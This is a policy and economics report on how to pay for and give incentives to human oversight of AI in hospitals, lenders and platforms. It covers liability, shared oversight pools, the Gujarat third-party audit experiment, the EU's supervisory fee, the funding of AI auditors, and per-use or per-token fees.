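Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, prefer liability. They object to human review because sampling has limits, expert reviewers are expensive, a reviewer may react too late to prevent harm, and experts would find the work dull or even bad for their mental health. A company liable for errors can choose the best way to prevent them, whether through better data, retraining the model or more reviewers.

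Liability can also affect how much a deployer uses AI. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explained that someone who has to pay for every accident will consider both how carefully and how often to act. Suppose that the tool saves the hospital $2 per routine X-ray but, even with careful review, causes $3 more harm on average than reading by hand. Under strict liability, the hospital would read those X-rays by hand. If it had to pay only when negligent, it would use the tool and gain $2 per X-ray, while patients would bear the $3 in added harm.

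Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability according to how often a system changes and what goes wrong with its data. They give the example of a car park that uses AI to read number plates. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should be liable for updating the system. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the operator should bear the loss. For systems that keep learning from new data, such as chatbots, the developer and deployer should be jointly liable for manipulation. Under this scheme, the developer would probably be liable for the fault with older X-ray machines. The scheme covers faults in data, so it does not settle who should pay for a shortage of radiologists at night.

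They would also stop developers of continually updated systems from using contracts to pass on to customers the duty to correct unlawful results. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, note that companies supplying AI to hospitals may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses to shift risk. Courts can hold developers liable for defective designs or missing warnings, and hospitals for careless vetting or monitoring. Few precedents involve AI, but courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who relied on faulty software. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that heavy liability for developers may favour large firms, which can bear legal risk more easily, and steer new products towards uses where the developer's liability is low.

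Liability works poorly when victims cannot trace errors. If only one victim in five discovers an error and wins full compensation, the hospital pays for only 20% of the harm, which is too little to justify the $4 review in the earlier example. Liability also works poorly against companies with little money. If a start-up with $2 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $100,000, but the start-up can expect to pay only $20,000.

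Full compensation can also make the party that receives it careless. In Coase's example, sparks from passing trains set fire to farmers' crops. If the railway paid for every burnt crop, farmers would have no reason to avoid planting beside the track. Similarly, a hospital would have little reason to look for AI errors if it could recover the full cost of each one from the developer.

A regulator can enforce a duty to employ overseers before anyone is harmed, and without relying on victims to trace errors. But it can count reviewers more easily than it can judge their work, so a hospital may meet the duty with review in name only. Adding liability gives the hospital a reason to make the review effective, as long as having a reviewer is not a complete defence in court. If it were, the hospital would do best to hire the cheapest reviewer the law accepts.

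The EU uses both approaches. The AI Act divides oversight duties between developers and deployers. Kretschmer and colleagues, writing about the drafts, describe the aim as giving each duty to the party best placed to deal with the risk, which is close to Calabresi's principle. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes developers strictly liable when defective AI injures people or damages their property or data. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient harmed by poor staffing at a hospital therefore still relies on national law, which usually requires proof of fault.

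### Payment by insurers, patients and the public

Liability and legal duties give a hospital reasons to hire reviewers but not the money to pay them. Insurers or public health programmes could provide that money through the fees they pay for care. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 109 reports on AI in eye care, argues that payment should cover human oversight, maintenance and safety monitoring as well as the AI test, but leaves open who should pay. In one screening programme it describes, specialists found that the AI had missed disease in 1.1% of the cases it did not refer. If a payer covered only the automated test, someone else would have to fund the review that found those cases.

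Including the cost of oversight in the AI's price may change whether a payer wants to fund it. Zhang and colleagues cite a modelling study in which AI screening for diabetic eye disease saved Australia's health system money in the long term. They also cite an analysis from urban China in which community screening was not cost-effective unless it became cheaper or more patients attended follow-up.

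Payers also have some power over how hospitals use AI. Natarajan and colleagues compare payers' reimbursement rules to the lists of medicines that insurers cover, because both affect what hospitals and patients can afford. An insurer could, for example, pay for AI readings only if the hospital reported its review rate and its reviewers' results on sentinel tasks.

Suppose an insurer covers all the hospital's patients and adds $3 to the fee for each X-ray the tool reads. The hospital would receive $30,000 a year, and an insurer with 200,000 members could recover this by raising annual premiums by 15 cents. Spreading the cost serves one of Calabresi's aims, but the fee rewards the hospital for using the tool even if its staff review the results carelessly. Charging patients $3 per X-ray instead would raise the same amount, but people who need more X-rays would pay more. If patients could decline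 the fee, the poorest might receive unchecked results.

A private insurer may also have less reason to pay than a public programme. An early diagnosis can save money years later, when the patient may have moved to another insurer. A government that covers people for life and also pays disability benefits keeps more of the savings, so it probably has reason to pay for more oversight. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, whether or not they ever used the hospital.

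Money alone may not be enough for a small hospital that has nobody with the technical skills to monitor AI. Hashimoto and colleagues expect many hospitals will need to work with other health systems, specialist medical societies and insurers to oversee it, but they do not say how the partners should split the cost.

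## Paying from a shared pool

In cost pooling, several units or organisations pay for oversight from a common fund. For example, ten small clinics that each need a few hours of AI expertise a week could hire one specialist between them. Pooling spreads fixed costs and can give reviewers some independence from the people whose work they check. But members may be tempted to pay in too little or ask for too much.

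### Central budgets, shared staff and industry levies

A pool can cover one organisation, a group of organisations or a whole industry. A bank, for example, can collect money from every division to fund an oversight office, whose head assigns reviewers to divisions. Clinics that share reviewers agree on how much each will pay, and a joint committee or one host clinic employs the reviewers. In an industry-wide pool, organisations pay a compulsory levy, which a regulator or an independent fund spends.

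| | Central budget | Shared staff | Industry levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Divisions of one organisation | Organisations that choose to join | Every company the law covers |
| Who spends the money | A central oversight office | A joint committee or host organisation | A regulator or independent fund |
| Who assigns the reviewers | The head of the office | A coordinator who answers to the members | The regulator or fund |

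Who assigns the reviewers matters as much as where the money comes from. If the bank's lending division can choose from the central office's list, it can keep asking for the most lenient reviewer. The pools also differ in how much independence they give reviewers. A central office is separate from the lending division but still belongs to the bank. Staff shared by ten clinics depend on each clinic for only a tenth of their pay, although a clinic can threaten to leave. A company cannot avoid a levy without leaving the industry.

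### Lower costs and earlier warnings

Suppose monitoring software, a specialist and an annual audit cost $50,000 a year however many clinics use them, and checking each clinic's own set-up costs another $8,000. A clinic on its own would pay $58,000, while ten clinics sharing the service would pay $130,000 in total, or $13,000 each.

Sharing also lets organisations hire scarce experts. Renda and colleagues, in their estimate for the European Commission, assumed that overseeing one AI system takes a tenth of a data scientist's time. A clinic with one system will struggle to recruit someone for so little work, but ten such clinics can together offer a full-time job.

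A shared team can also detect faults sooner because it sees more cases. Suppose an AI tool normally makes an error in 1% of cases, and a software update raises this to 3%. A clinic with 100 cases a month might investigate whenever it finds three or more errors in a month. It would notice the fault in 58% of months and raise a false alarm in 8% of months when nothing was wrong. Ten clinics with 1,000 cases a month between them could set the threshold at 20 errors. They would notice the fault in about 98% of months and raise a false alarm about once in 300 months. These figures assume that someone identifies every error, which is often the hardest part of monitoring.

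Comparing clinics can also help locate the cause. If errors rise at only one clinic, the cause is probably local, like the changed template that damaged diagnosis coding at UW Health. If they rise everywhere in the same week, the developer's latest update is a more likely cause.

There is little published evidence on how much hospitals or public bodies save by sharing AI oversight, so the size of the savings is uncertain. They shrink if each clinic uses a different AI tool, because the specialist then has to learn ten systems and can no longer combine their error counts.

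### Free riding and overuse

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose every dollar spent on monitoring saves the ten clinics $3 in total, or 30 cents each. If they all contribute a dollar, each gets back $3. But each clinic gets back only 30 cents from its own dollar, so it does better to contribute nothing and hope the others pay.

The members can refuse to review a non-payer's cases, but they cannot so easily keep other benefits to themselves. If their monitoring leads a developer to correct its model, every customer receives the correction, including clinics that never joined. A compulsory levy solves this problem if the law covers everyone who benefits.

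The opposite problem is that members overuse the pool once it exists. Suppose the ten clinics split all costs equally and a review costs $20. A clinic that requests a review pays only $2, so it gains from any review worth more than $2 to it, even though the group spends $20.

Say each clinic has 1,000 cases a year, and the value of reviewing a case ranges evenly from nothing to $40.

| Per clinic, per year | Each clinic pays for its own reviews | Ten clinics split the cost equally |
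|---|---|---|
| Reviews requested | 500 | 950 |
| Value of the reviews | $15,000 | $19,950 |
| Cost to the clinic | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| Net gain | $5,000 | $950 |

No clinic ends up with cheap reviews, because each clinic also pays for the others' requests. If the pool has a fixed number of reviewers, overuse causes a queue instead of a higher bill, and urgent cases wait behind trivial ones.

This calculation counts only what a review is worth to the clinic. When AI errors mostly harm other people, clinics request too few reviews at full price, and a discount can help. In the earlier example, a $4 review prevented $7 of harm, but the deployer bore only $1.40 of that harm, so it declined to pay. It would request the review if a pool charged it 40 cents, a tenth of the cost. The ideal discount would make the deployer's share of the cost match its share of the harm. That share is 20% here,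 so the deployer should pay 80 cents. At 40 cents, it would also request $4 reviews that prevent only $2 of harm.

A pool can limit overuse by splitting its fixed costs among member clinics and charging them the full price of each review they request, but then they again have a reason to request too few. The pool's staff could instead choose the cases, partly at random and partly by risk. Clinics would then make no requests and couldn't steer reviewers away from their worst work. The staff would need access to every clinic's outputs, which raises questions about patients' privacy.

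### Disputes over shares and weak local knowledge

Members also have to agree on how to divide the bill. Suppose one of the ten clinics handles 55% of the cases and the other nine handle 5% each. If they divide the $130,000 by volume, the largest clinic owes $71,500. It could run its own oversight for $58,000, so it would save money by leaving. The remaining nine would then pay about $13,600 each, up from $6,500.

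An equal split of $13,000 each would keep the large clinic in the pool, but the small ones might think it unfair. The large clinic adds only $8,000 to the pool's costs and saves $58,000 by joining. Any contribution from it between those two figures leaves both it and the small clinics better off than they would be apart, and the exact amount depends on who bargains harder.

Shared reviewers may also know too little about each site. Someone who works for ten clinics may not know that one of them still uses an old X-ray machine, or that its patients are unusually old. A local contact can supply these details, but paying for one brings back some of the staffing cost the clinics wanted to share.

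### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying reviewers from a pool comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors, who therefore had a reason to report what the plants wanted. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($510) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings.

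Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half in a treatment group and left the others under the old rules. For the treatment group, they made four changes over two years:

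- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $960) per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

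Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% of them over it. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

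The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more pollution at treatment plants than at plants that paid them directly, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. Some misreporting remained. For soot and dust, 39% of the treatment auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

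The plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

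The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall in pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punishes plants. It disconnected, or threatened to close, more than 70% of plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but fewer than 10% of those that exceeded it by less than half. Accurate audits therefore gave the worst polluters much more reason to fear punishment. The estimate is also sensitive to a few very high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the average reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations.

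### How much of the effect came from the pool

The experiment cannot isolate the pool's effect because the researchers tested all the changes together. They argue that the changes depended on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor paid from the pool would still gain by being lenient. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee without doing more work, or accept a bribe as well.

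Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. Plants under the old rules showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonus itself made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time.

The same project also tested whether more checking would help if the auditors' incentives stayed the same. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a separate report that the researchers wrote for one of their funders, describes extra government inspections carried out by retired officials at randomly chosen plants. These raised the average number of inspections per plant from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator sent more warnings, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.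 For a deployer, the equivalent would be reviewers flagging more errors that no one acts on.

The experiment also did not test whether members would keep a pool going, because the researchers had raised the money themselves. They proposed that plants pay into it in future and noted that the regulator already charged plants for other services. Proper audits would cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the repeat readings another $180. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost, including some new pollution equipment, at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. According to the report to the funder, such estimates are too uncertain to show that the reform was worth its cost.

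Gujarat's auditors were outside firms competing for clients, unlike a hospital's own reviewers. They also measured physical quantities that someone else could remeasure a week later. Two competent reviewers may disagree about a loan application, so a disagreement there would be weaker evidence of carelessness.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator approved the reform in 2012 and introduced it across the state in 2015, after a court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, found that the regulator had still not introduced repeat readings on site. Instead, officials checked the auditors' reports themselves.

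Nobody told 3ie why Gujarat had trouble sustaining the repeat readings, which a pool of money is supposed to fund. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have played a part. Repeat readings need skilled people every year, while random assignment takes only a computer program. The experiment's 80% reduction in false reports may not apply to the statewide scheme, because auditors who do not expect a second reading have less reason to be accurate.

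Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but changed nothing. Unlike Gujarat, these states had no system of outside auditors and no court order requiring one.

### Shared data protection officers

European data protection law already allows organisations to share oversight staff. Under Article 37 of the GDPR, a corporate group may appoint a single data protection officer if every establishment can easily reach that person. Several public bodies may also share an officer if this suits their size and structure. The officer can be an employee or a contractor. Each organisation remains responsible for its own compliance.

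A shared pool could suit AI monitoring and internal audit, which take a modest amount of time and require similar skills in every organisation. Suppose eight town councils share an officer who works 1,600 hours a year. Each gets 200 hours, or about four hours a week. If assessing a new AI system takes 40 hours and all eight councils introduce one in the same month, the officer has more than two months of work to do at once, so the councils need to agree in advance whose system the officer will assess first.

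Sharing can also hide a shortage of staff, because every council can name a qualified officer even if that officer has little time for it. A 2023 survey by European authorities found that some data protection officers had too few resources, although it is unclear how much sharing contributed. An outside officer with many clients also faces some of the pressure that Gujarat's auditors did, because a client can let the contract lapse despite the GDPR's protection against dismissal.

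The EU AI Act has no equivalent of Article 37, but its Article 26 does not require human overseers to be the deployer's own employees, so clinics could probably share them. Each clinic would still have to give the shared overseer the power to stop its system, and somebody would have to be available when problems arose at two clinics at once.

### The EU's fee on large online platforms

The EU already charges an industry for its own supervision under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. The European Commission supervises services that about 10% of the EU's population use each month, and their owners pay an annual fee to cover the cost. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to these services in August 2026 as a very large search engine, so the companies charged now include an AI developer.

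The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how to divide the bill. In simplified form, the fee for each service before any cap is:

C × (U × T) / (sum of U × T for all services)

C is the Commission's estimated cost for the following year, U reflects the service's average monthly users in the EU, and T reflects how many days of the year it was on the list. A company's total fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year. If the cap lowers one company's fee, the other companies pay the difference in proportion to their users, until they reach their own caps.

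Suppose the cost is €50 million and three companies each run one service all year.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 250 million | 150 million | 100 million |
| Fee before the cap | €25 million | €15 million | €10 million |
| Worldwide net income | €80 billion | A loss | €30 billion |
| Cap | €40 million | €0 | €15 million |
| Final fee | €35.7 million | €0 | €14.3 million |

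Company B has 150 million users but pays nothing, and its rivals pay for its supervision. The cap protects companies that cannot afford the fee. But a fast-growing AI company may make a loss because it is spending heavily on expansion, and a similar cap would exempt it just as it needed more supervision.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records that the fee raised €54.8 million in 2025 to pay for supervision in 2026, and that every company paid on time. But the Commission spent only €42.6 million of the €58.2 million it had expected to spend on this work in 2025, partly because it recruited 80 new staff later than planned. It will take the surplus of €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. A fund for AI oversight could also have difficulty spending its money, since it would need people with skills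 that are already scarce.

The companies have mostly fought over how to divide the bill. To compare services, the Commission estimated their user numbers by a common method, using data from two outside firms. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the companies' own figures. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that a common method was reasonable, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others and the companies counted their users in different ways.

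TikTok still won on a point of procedure. The Commission had attached its counting method to the individual fee decisions, but the judges held that it belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation to which the European Parliament and member states can object. The court therefore annulled the decision setting TikTok's 2023 fee. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the same result for Facebook and Instagram.

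The companies did not get their money back immediately. The court kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final, partly because refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. Both rulings were under appeal in March 2026, when the Commission listed eleven pending cases about the fee. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newer cases also challenge the use of a whole corporate group's profits to calculate the cap.

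A levy for AI oversight would need an equally precise rule, and the number of users would be a poor basis for one. A chatbot that suggests recipes to 50 million people may need less supervision than a tool that helps 200 hospitals diagnose cancer. A levy based on risk would match the need for oversight more closely, but it would give companies even more to dispute.

### Proposals to fund AI auditors

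Organisations that assess the most advanced AI models currently rely on philanthropy and on payments from the developers they assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors who compete for developers' contracts may approve whatever they see. The paper lists alternatives: insurers could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, business customers in high-risk fields could contribute, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. A scheme could also combine these sources.

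Even a small levy could make a large difference, because only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessments of advanced AI, according to an estimate by Brundage and colleagues. If the companies covered had combined annual revenue of $50 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $50 million a year, enough for 200 auditors at $250,000 each.

An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to pay for an accurate audit, because it wants to know how likely those losses are. But this applies only to harm that could lead to a claim. An insurer has little to gain from finding wrongful loan refusals if the applicants never learn that AI was involved.

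Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these models because evidence about their effectiveness is limited, and they call for more research. They do propose an independent body that would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Its checks would serve a similar purpose to the repeat readings in Gujarat.

### Using a levy for deployers' own staff

These proposals concern outside auditors who examine developers. Several things would have to change before a levy could pay for oversight staff inside hospitals, banks and public agencies.

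A levy on deployers would have to reach thousands of organisations, many of them small, whereas the EU's platform fee covered only 24 services at the end of 2025. Charging developers would be simpler, although they would pass some of the cost on in their prices. The fund would also need to define oversight. If it repaid hospitals for every hour of review, a hospital could relabel its radiologists' ordinary work as oversight and claim repayment for it.

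The hardest thing to change is who employs the reviewers. If a hospital receives the money and still employs them, it controls their promotions, their workloads and which cases they review. The fund could employ the reviewers and assign them to hospitals, as the researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. But a radiologist has to check an urgent scan within minutes, often with knowledge of the patient, and a hospital that is legally responsible for the diagnosis will want to choose who makes it. Outside staff are therefore better suited to monitoring and audits than to everyday review of outputs.

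A levy could also pay for outsiders to recheck a sample of the work of reviewers the deployer still pays. If a fund rechecked 250 of the hypothetical lender's 5,000 monthly reviews at $6 each, it would spend $1,500 a month, or 5% of what the lender spends on the reviews themselves. About five of the rechecked drafts would contain an AI error, too few to judge the team by. A year of rechecks would include about 60 such drafts, enough to estimate the share of errors the lender's reviewers catch, give or take about 12 percentage points.

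## Charging for each use of AI

A levy can fund outside rechecks of some of a lender's reviews, but the lender still has to fund the reviews themselves. One way to fund them is a per-unit charge, a fee for each AI output, session or token, so that the money for oversight grows with the use of AI. The fee could be an internal charge to a department, a surcharge on customers, or a tax. These differ in who pays, who receives the money, and how likely it is to reach the reviewers.

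### Internal fees, customer surcharges and taxes

An internal fee moves money within one organisation. The hypothetical lender could set up a central oversight office that bills the lending desk for each draft the AI writes. The desk would then record oversight as one of its own costs, alongside wages.

A customer surcharge brings in money from outside the organisation. If the lender needs $0.50 per application for oversight and approves 60% of applications, it could add about $0.83 to the price of each loan. Customers cannot tell whether the lender spends that money on reviewers, so the surcharge secures money for oversight only if the lender sets it aside for that purpose. A tax on AI use goes to a government, usually through the developer, and the government may spend it on something other than oversight.

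Charging for each use of AI doesn't determine how reviewers are paid or who ultimately bears the cost. For example, the lender can collect a fee for every draft and still pay its reviewers a salary.

### The formula for an internal fee

The fee per output that exactly covers the cost of oversight is:

r × m × w + F/V

Here r is the review rate, m the minutes per review, w the cost of a reviewer's minute, F the monthly fixed cost and V the number of outputs a month. The lender checks 5% of its drafts for 6 minutes each at $1 a minute, so reviewers' time costs $0.30 per draft, averaged over all drafts. Suppose monitoring software, training and audits cost another $20,000 a month. Over 100,000 drafts, that adds $0.20 per draft, which brings the fee to $0.50.

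If the volume halves, the fixed cost per draft doubles and the fee needed to cover costs rises to $0.70. An office that kept charging $0.50 would collect $25,000 and spend $35,000.

The fixed cost also makes one department's bill depend on what others do. Suppose the mortgage desk produces 60,000 of the drafts and the personal-loan desk 40,000. If the personal-loan desk halves its use of AI, the fee rises to $0.55 for everyone. The mortgage desk's bill goes up from $30,000 to $33,000 a month, although the desk has changed nothing. The mortgage desk may then cut its own use, which would raise the fee again.

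Companies that sell computing for AI have a similar problem. When several customers use a model at once, the computer reads the model's stored weights once for all of them, so each request costs less on a busy machine. In *Token-as-a-Utility*, Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) prove that no fixed price per request can match the cost exactly at every level of traffic. They suggest charging separately for reserved capacity and for use, as electricity companies often do. In their experiments, a flat price per token mispriced customers' use by a factor of 7.36. Basing the price on the computing involved, corrected for how busy the machine was, reduced that factor to 1.06.

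The lender could do the same by charging the mortgage desk $12,000 a month and the personal-loan desk $8,000, plus $0.30 per draft. The mortgage desk would then pay $30,000 whatever the other desk did. The lower fee per draft also leads to better decisions. Suppose a desk could use AI for another 10,000 drafts a month and save $0.40 on each. Overseeing them would cost the bank $0.30 each, so the bank would gain $1,000 a month. But a desk charged $0.50 per draft would not use AI for them.

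### Charging for every output or only for reviewed ones

A fee on every output makes departments weigh the cost of oversight before they expand their use of AI. Suppose a desk wants AI to write 20,000 routine letters a month, which would save $0.20 per letter, or $4,000. Checking them at the usual review rate and time would cost $6,000. If the oversight office pays for that, the desk sees only the saving and the bank loses $2,000 a month. A fee of $0.30 per letter would stop the desk from going ahead. The bank might also decide that routine letters need less checking. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of 1% of the letters, oversight would cost only $0.02 per letter and the project would be worthwhile.

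The oversight office could instead charge the desk $6 for each draft that somebody reviews. This seems fair, since the desk pays for the work it causes, but it also gives the desk a reason to avoid review, most easily by labelling risky cases as low-risk.

Suppose 20,000 of the lender's 100,000 drafts are high-risk. Reviewers check one in five of these and one in 80 of the rest, which is still 5,000 reviews. Errors affect 6% of the high-risk drafts and 1% of the others, so 2% of all drafts contain errors, as before. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the drafts they check. The table shows what happens if the desk labels half of its high-risk drafts as low-risk.

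| Per month | Honest labels | Half of high-risk drafts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts labelled high-risk | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviews | 5,000 | 3,125 |
| Desk's bill at $6 per review | $30,000 | $18,750 |
| Errors corrected | 150 | About 83 |

Honest labels let reviewers correct 150 errors a month, compared with 60 for the same money when the lender picks drafts at random. Mislabelling loses most of that gain but saves the desk $11,250 a month.

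If the desk paid for every draft at a flat rate, mislabelling would not reduce its bill. But the desk might still prefer the low-risk label because reviews delay loans and sometimes block them. The oversight office would also have less reason to object, since it would collect the same money for 1,875 fewer reviews. To counter this, the bank could require the office to spend any surplus on further reviews.

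Researchers seem to have published little on internal fees for AI oversight, so the case for any remedy rests on reasoning about incentives.

### Risk-weighted rates

A risk-weighted rate is a higher fee for outputs that need more review. At the review rates above, reviewers' time costs $1.20 per high-risk draft and $0.075 per low-risk one. Departments charged this way would see that a high-risk use of AI costs 16 times as much to oversee as a low-risk one.

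However, the weighting does not discourage mislabelling. Each mislabelled draft saves the desk $1.125, so 10,000 of them save $11,250, the same as under a charge per review. Risk-weighted rates therefore work only if someone other than the desk assigns the labels. The oversight office could base the labels on facts that the desk cannot easily change, such as the size of the loan or whether the AI recommends a refusal.

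If the desk does assign the labels, the office can check a sample of them. In the example, 10,000 of the 90,000 drafts labelled low-risk are actually high-risk, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 22 wrong labels. Looking for extra mistakes in the AI's work would be a much weaker check on the labels. Reviewers would correct about 11 errors a month in the drafts labelled low-risk, compared with about seven if all of those drafts were low-risk, and chance could explain the difference.

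The office could also fine the desk for wrong labels. If it checked 2% of low-risk labels, a fine of $56.25 for each wrong one it found would cancel the expected saving of $1.125. The desk would pay the same fine for honest mistakes, so the categories would have to be clear.

### Minimum review rates and a base budget

A minimum review rate is mainly useful as a source of information, because it guarantees that some drafts in every category reach a reviewer. Without one, the lender would learn nothing about errors in the drafts it considered safe. But a minimum is an expensive way to correct errors. Raising the rate for low-risk drafts from 1.25% to 3% would add 1,400 reviews a month at a cost of $8,400 and correct about eight more errors, or roughly $1,000 per correction. The same money spent on high-risk drafts would correct about 50. The higher minimum would also reduce the reward for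 mislabelling only slightly, from $1.125 to $1.02 per draft.

A base budget is a fixed sum that departments pay regardless of how much they use AI. It protects oversight from a sudden fall in volume, and a department cannot reduce it by changing labels. The table compares the review rate the lender could afford under three ways of raising the money, each of which raises $50,000 at the normal volume. The office pays its fixed costs of $20,000 first and spends the rest on reviews.

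| Drafts a month | $0.50 per draft | $20,000 base plus $0.30 per draft | $38,000 base plus $0.12 per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.7% | 5% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 200,000 | 6.7% | 5% | 3.5% |

With no base budget, a fall in volume leaves little money for reviews, because the fixed costs use up most of it. A $20,000 base keeps the review rate at 5% at any volume, but only if the lender can hire and dismiss reviewers as quickly as the volume changes. Salaried reviewers cost the same in a quiet month, which is the argument for the $38,000 base. It covers the wages for 3,000 reviews, so when volume falls, those reviewers can check a larger share of the drafts. The lender would have to raise this base as its use of AI grew, or the review rate would gradually fall.

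### Tokens, sessions and decisions

The lender has so far counted drafts, but the developer may bill it in another unit. The Business Times' *The end of tokenmaxxing?* describes AI companies' move from flat subscriptions to charges based on use. A deployer could fund oversight by adding a percentage to this bill, which would be simple because the developer already counts usage. But developers choose units that suit their own costs, and those units often measure a reviewer's workload poorly.

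The number of tokens in a text varies with the language and the vendor. Natarajan and colleagues cite a comparison in which a Spanish text needed 1.57 times as many tokens as its English equivalent under one OpenAI tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and 1.33 times as many under another. If the lender charged $0.001 per token, a 500-token draft in English would carry a fee of $0.50. The same draft in Spanish would carry a fee of $0.79 or $0.67, depending on the tokenizer, although a Spanish-speaking reviewer would need no more time to check it. The desk would therefore have a small financial reason to prefer English-speaking customers. Aun and colleagues cite research that found differences of up to fifteenfold between other languages for the same text.

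The number of tokens also depends on how staff use the system. In a study that Natarajan and colleagues describe, putting 50 questions about clinical records into a single prompt cost up to 17 times less than asking them separately. A percentage fee for oversight would have fallen by the same proportion, but a reviewer would still have had 50 answers to check. A model can also produce thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before a one-line answer, which would raise the fee without giving the reviewer more to check. The National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* makes a similar point about taxes, saying that the burden would depend on which model a business used, regardless of the value or difficulty of the work.

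Deployers cannot easily check the token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows that charging per token gives developers a financial reason to overstate the number of tokens, and that customers cannot prove when they have done so. If the count were overstated, an oversight fee based on it would be too high.

A session is no better defined. Microsoft charges $0.25 per session for Dragon Copilot, an AI assistant for clinicians. Natarajan and colleagues point out that an outpatient visit counts as one session, while a hospital stay may count as several. Running time has the same weakness. Anthropic charges 8 cents for each hour a managed agent runs, and in that hour the agent might write one report or send 500 emails.

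The unit that best matches the need for review is probably a decision that takes effect, such as a refused loan, a letter sent to a customer or a change to a patient's record. Harm usually begins when somebody acts on an output, so checks matter most at that point. If an AI agent takes 200 steps to prepare one refund, the deployer would charge for the refund and for any other step that changed something outside the system. The deployer could then multiply the number of decisions in each category by a standard review time, for example six minutes for a loan and two for a routine letter.

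Departments could still manipulate this unit by combining decisions, so a single letter that refuses a loan and cuts the customer's overdraft should count as two. The deployer also has to relate its own count to the developer's invoice to compare the cost of oversight with the cost of the AI. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that contracts state how the vendor's units correspond to the hospital's budgeting units, and that vendors disclose any change in prices or definitions.

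### Token taxes proposed in 2026

Several people proposed taxes on tokens in 2026, mostly because they feared that AI would take jobs and reduce income tax revenue. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, urges researchers to study a tax set as a percentage of the price of tokens, and uses 10% as an example. The money would go to the government of the customer's country, even if the model runs elsewhere.

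Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. Their proposal follows the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who argue in Brookings' *Future tax policy* that taxing people's consumption of AI services, unlike taxing the underlying equipment, does not deter investment. But lenders and hospitals mostly use AI as an input to their own services, so the tax would probably miss much of the AI use that most needs oversight.

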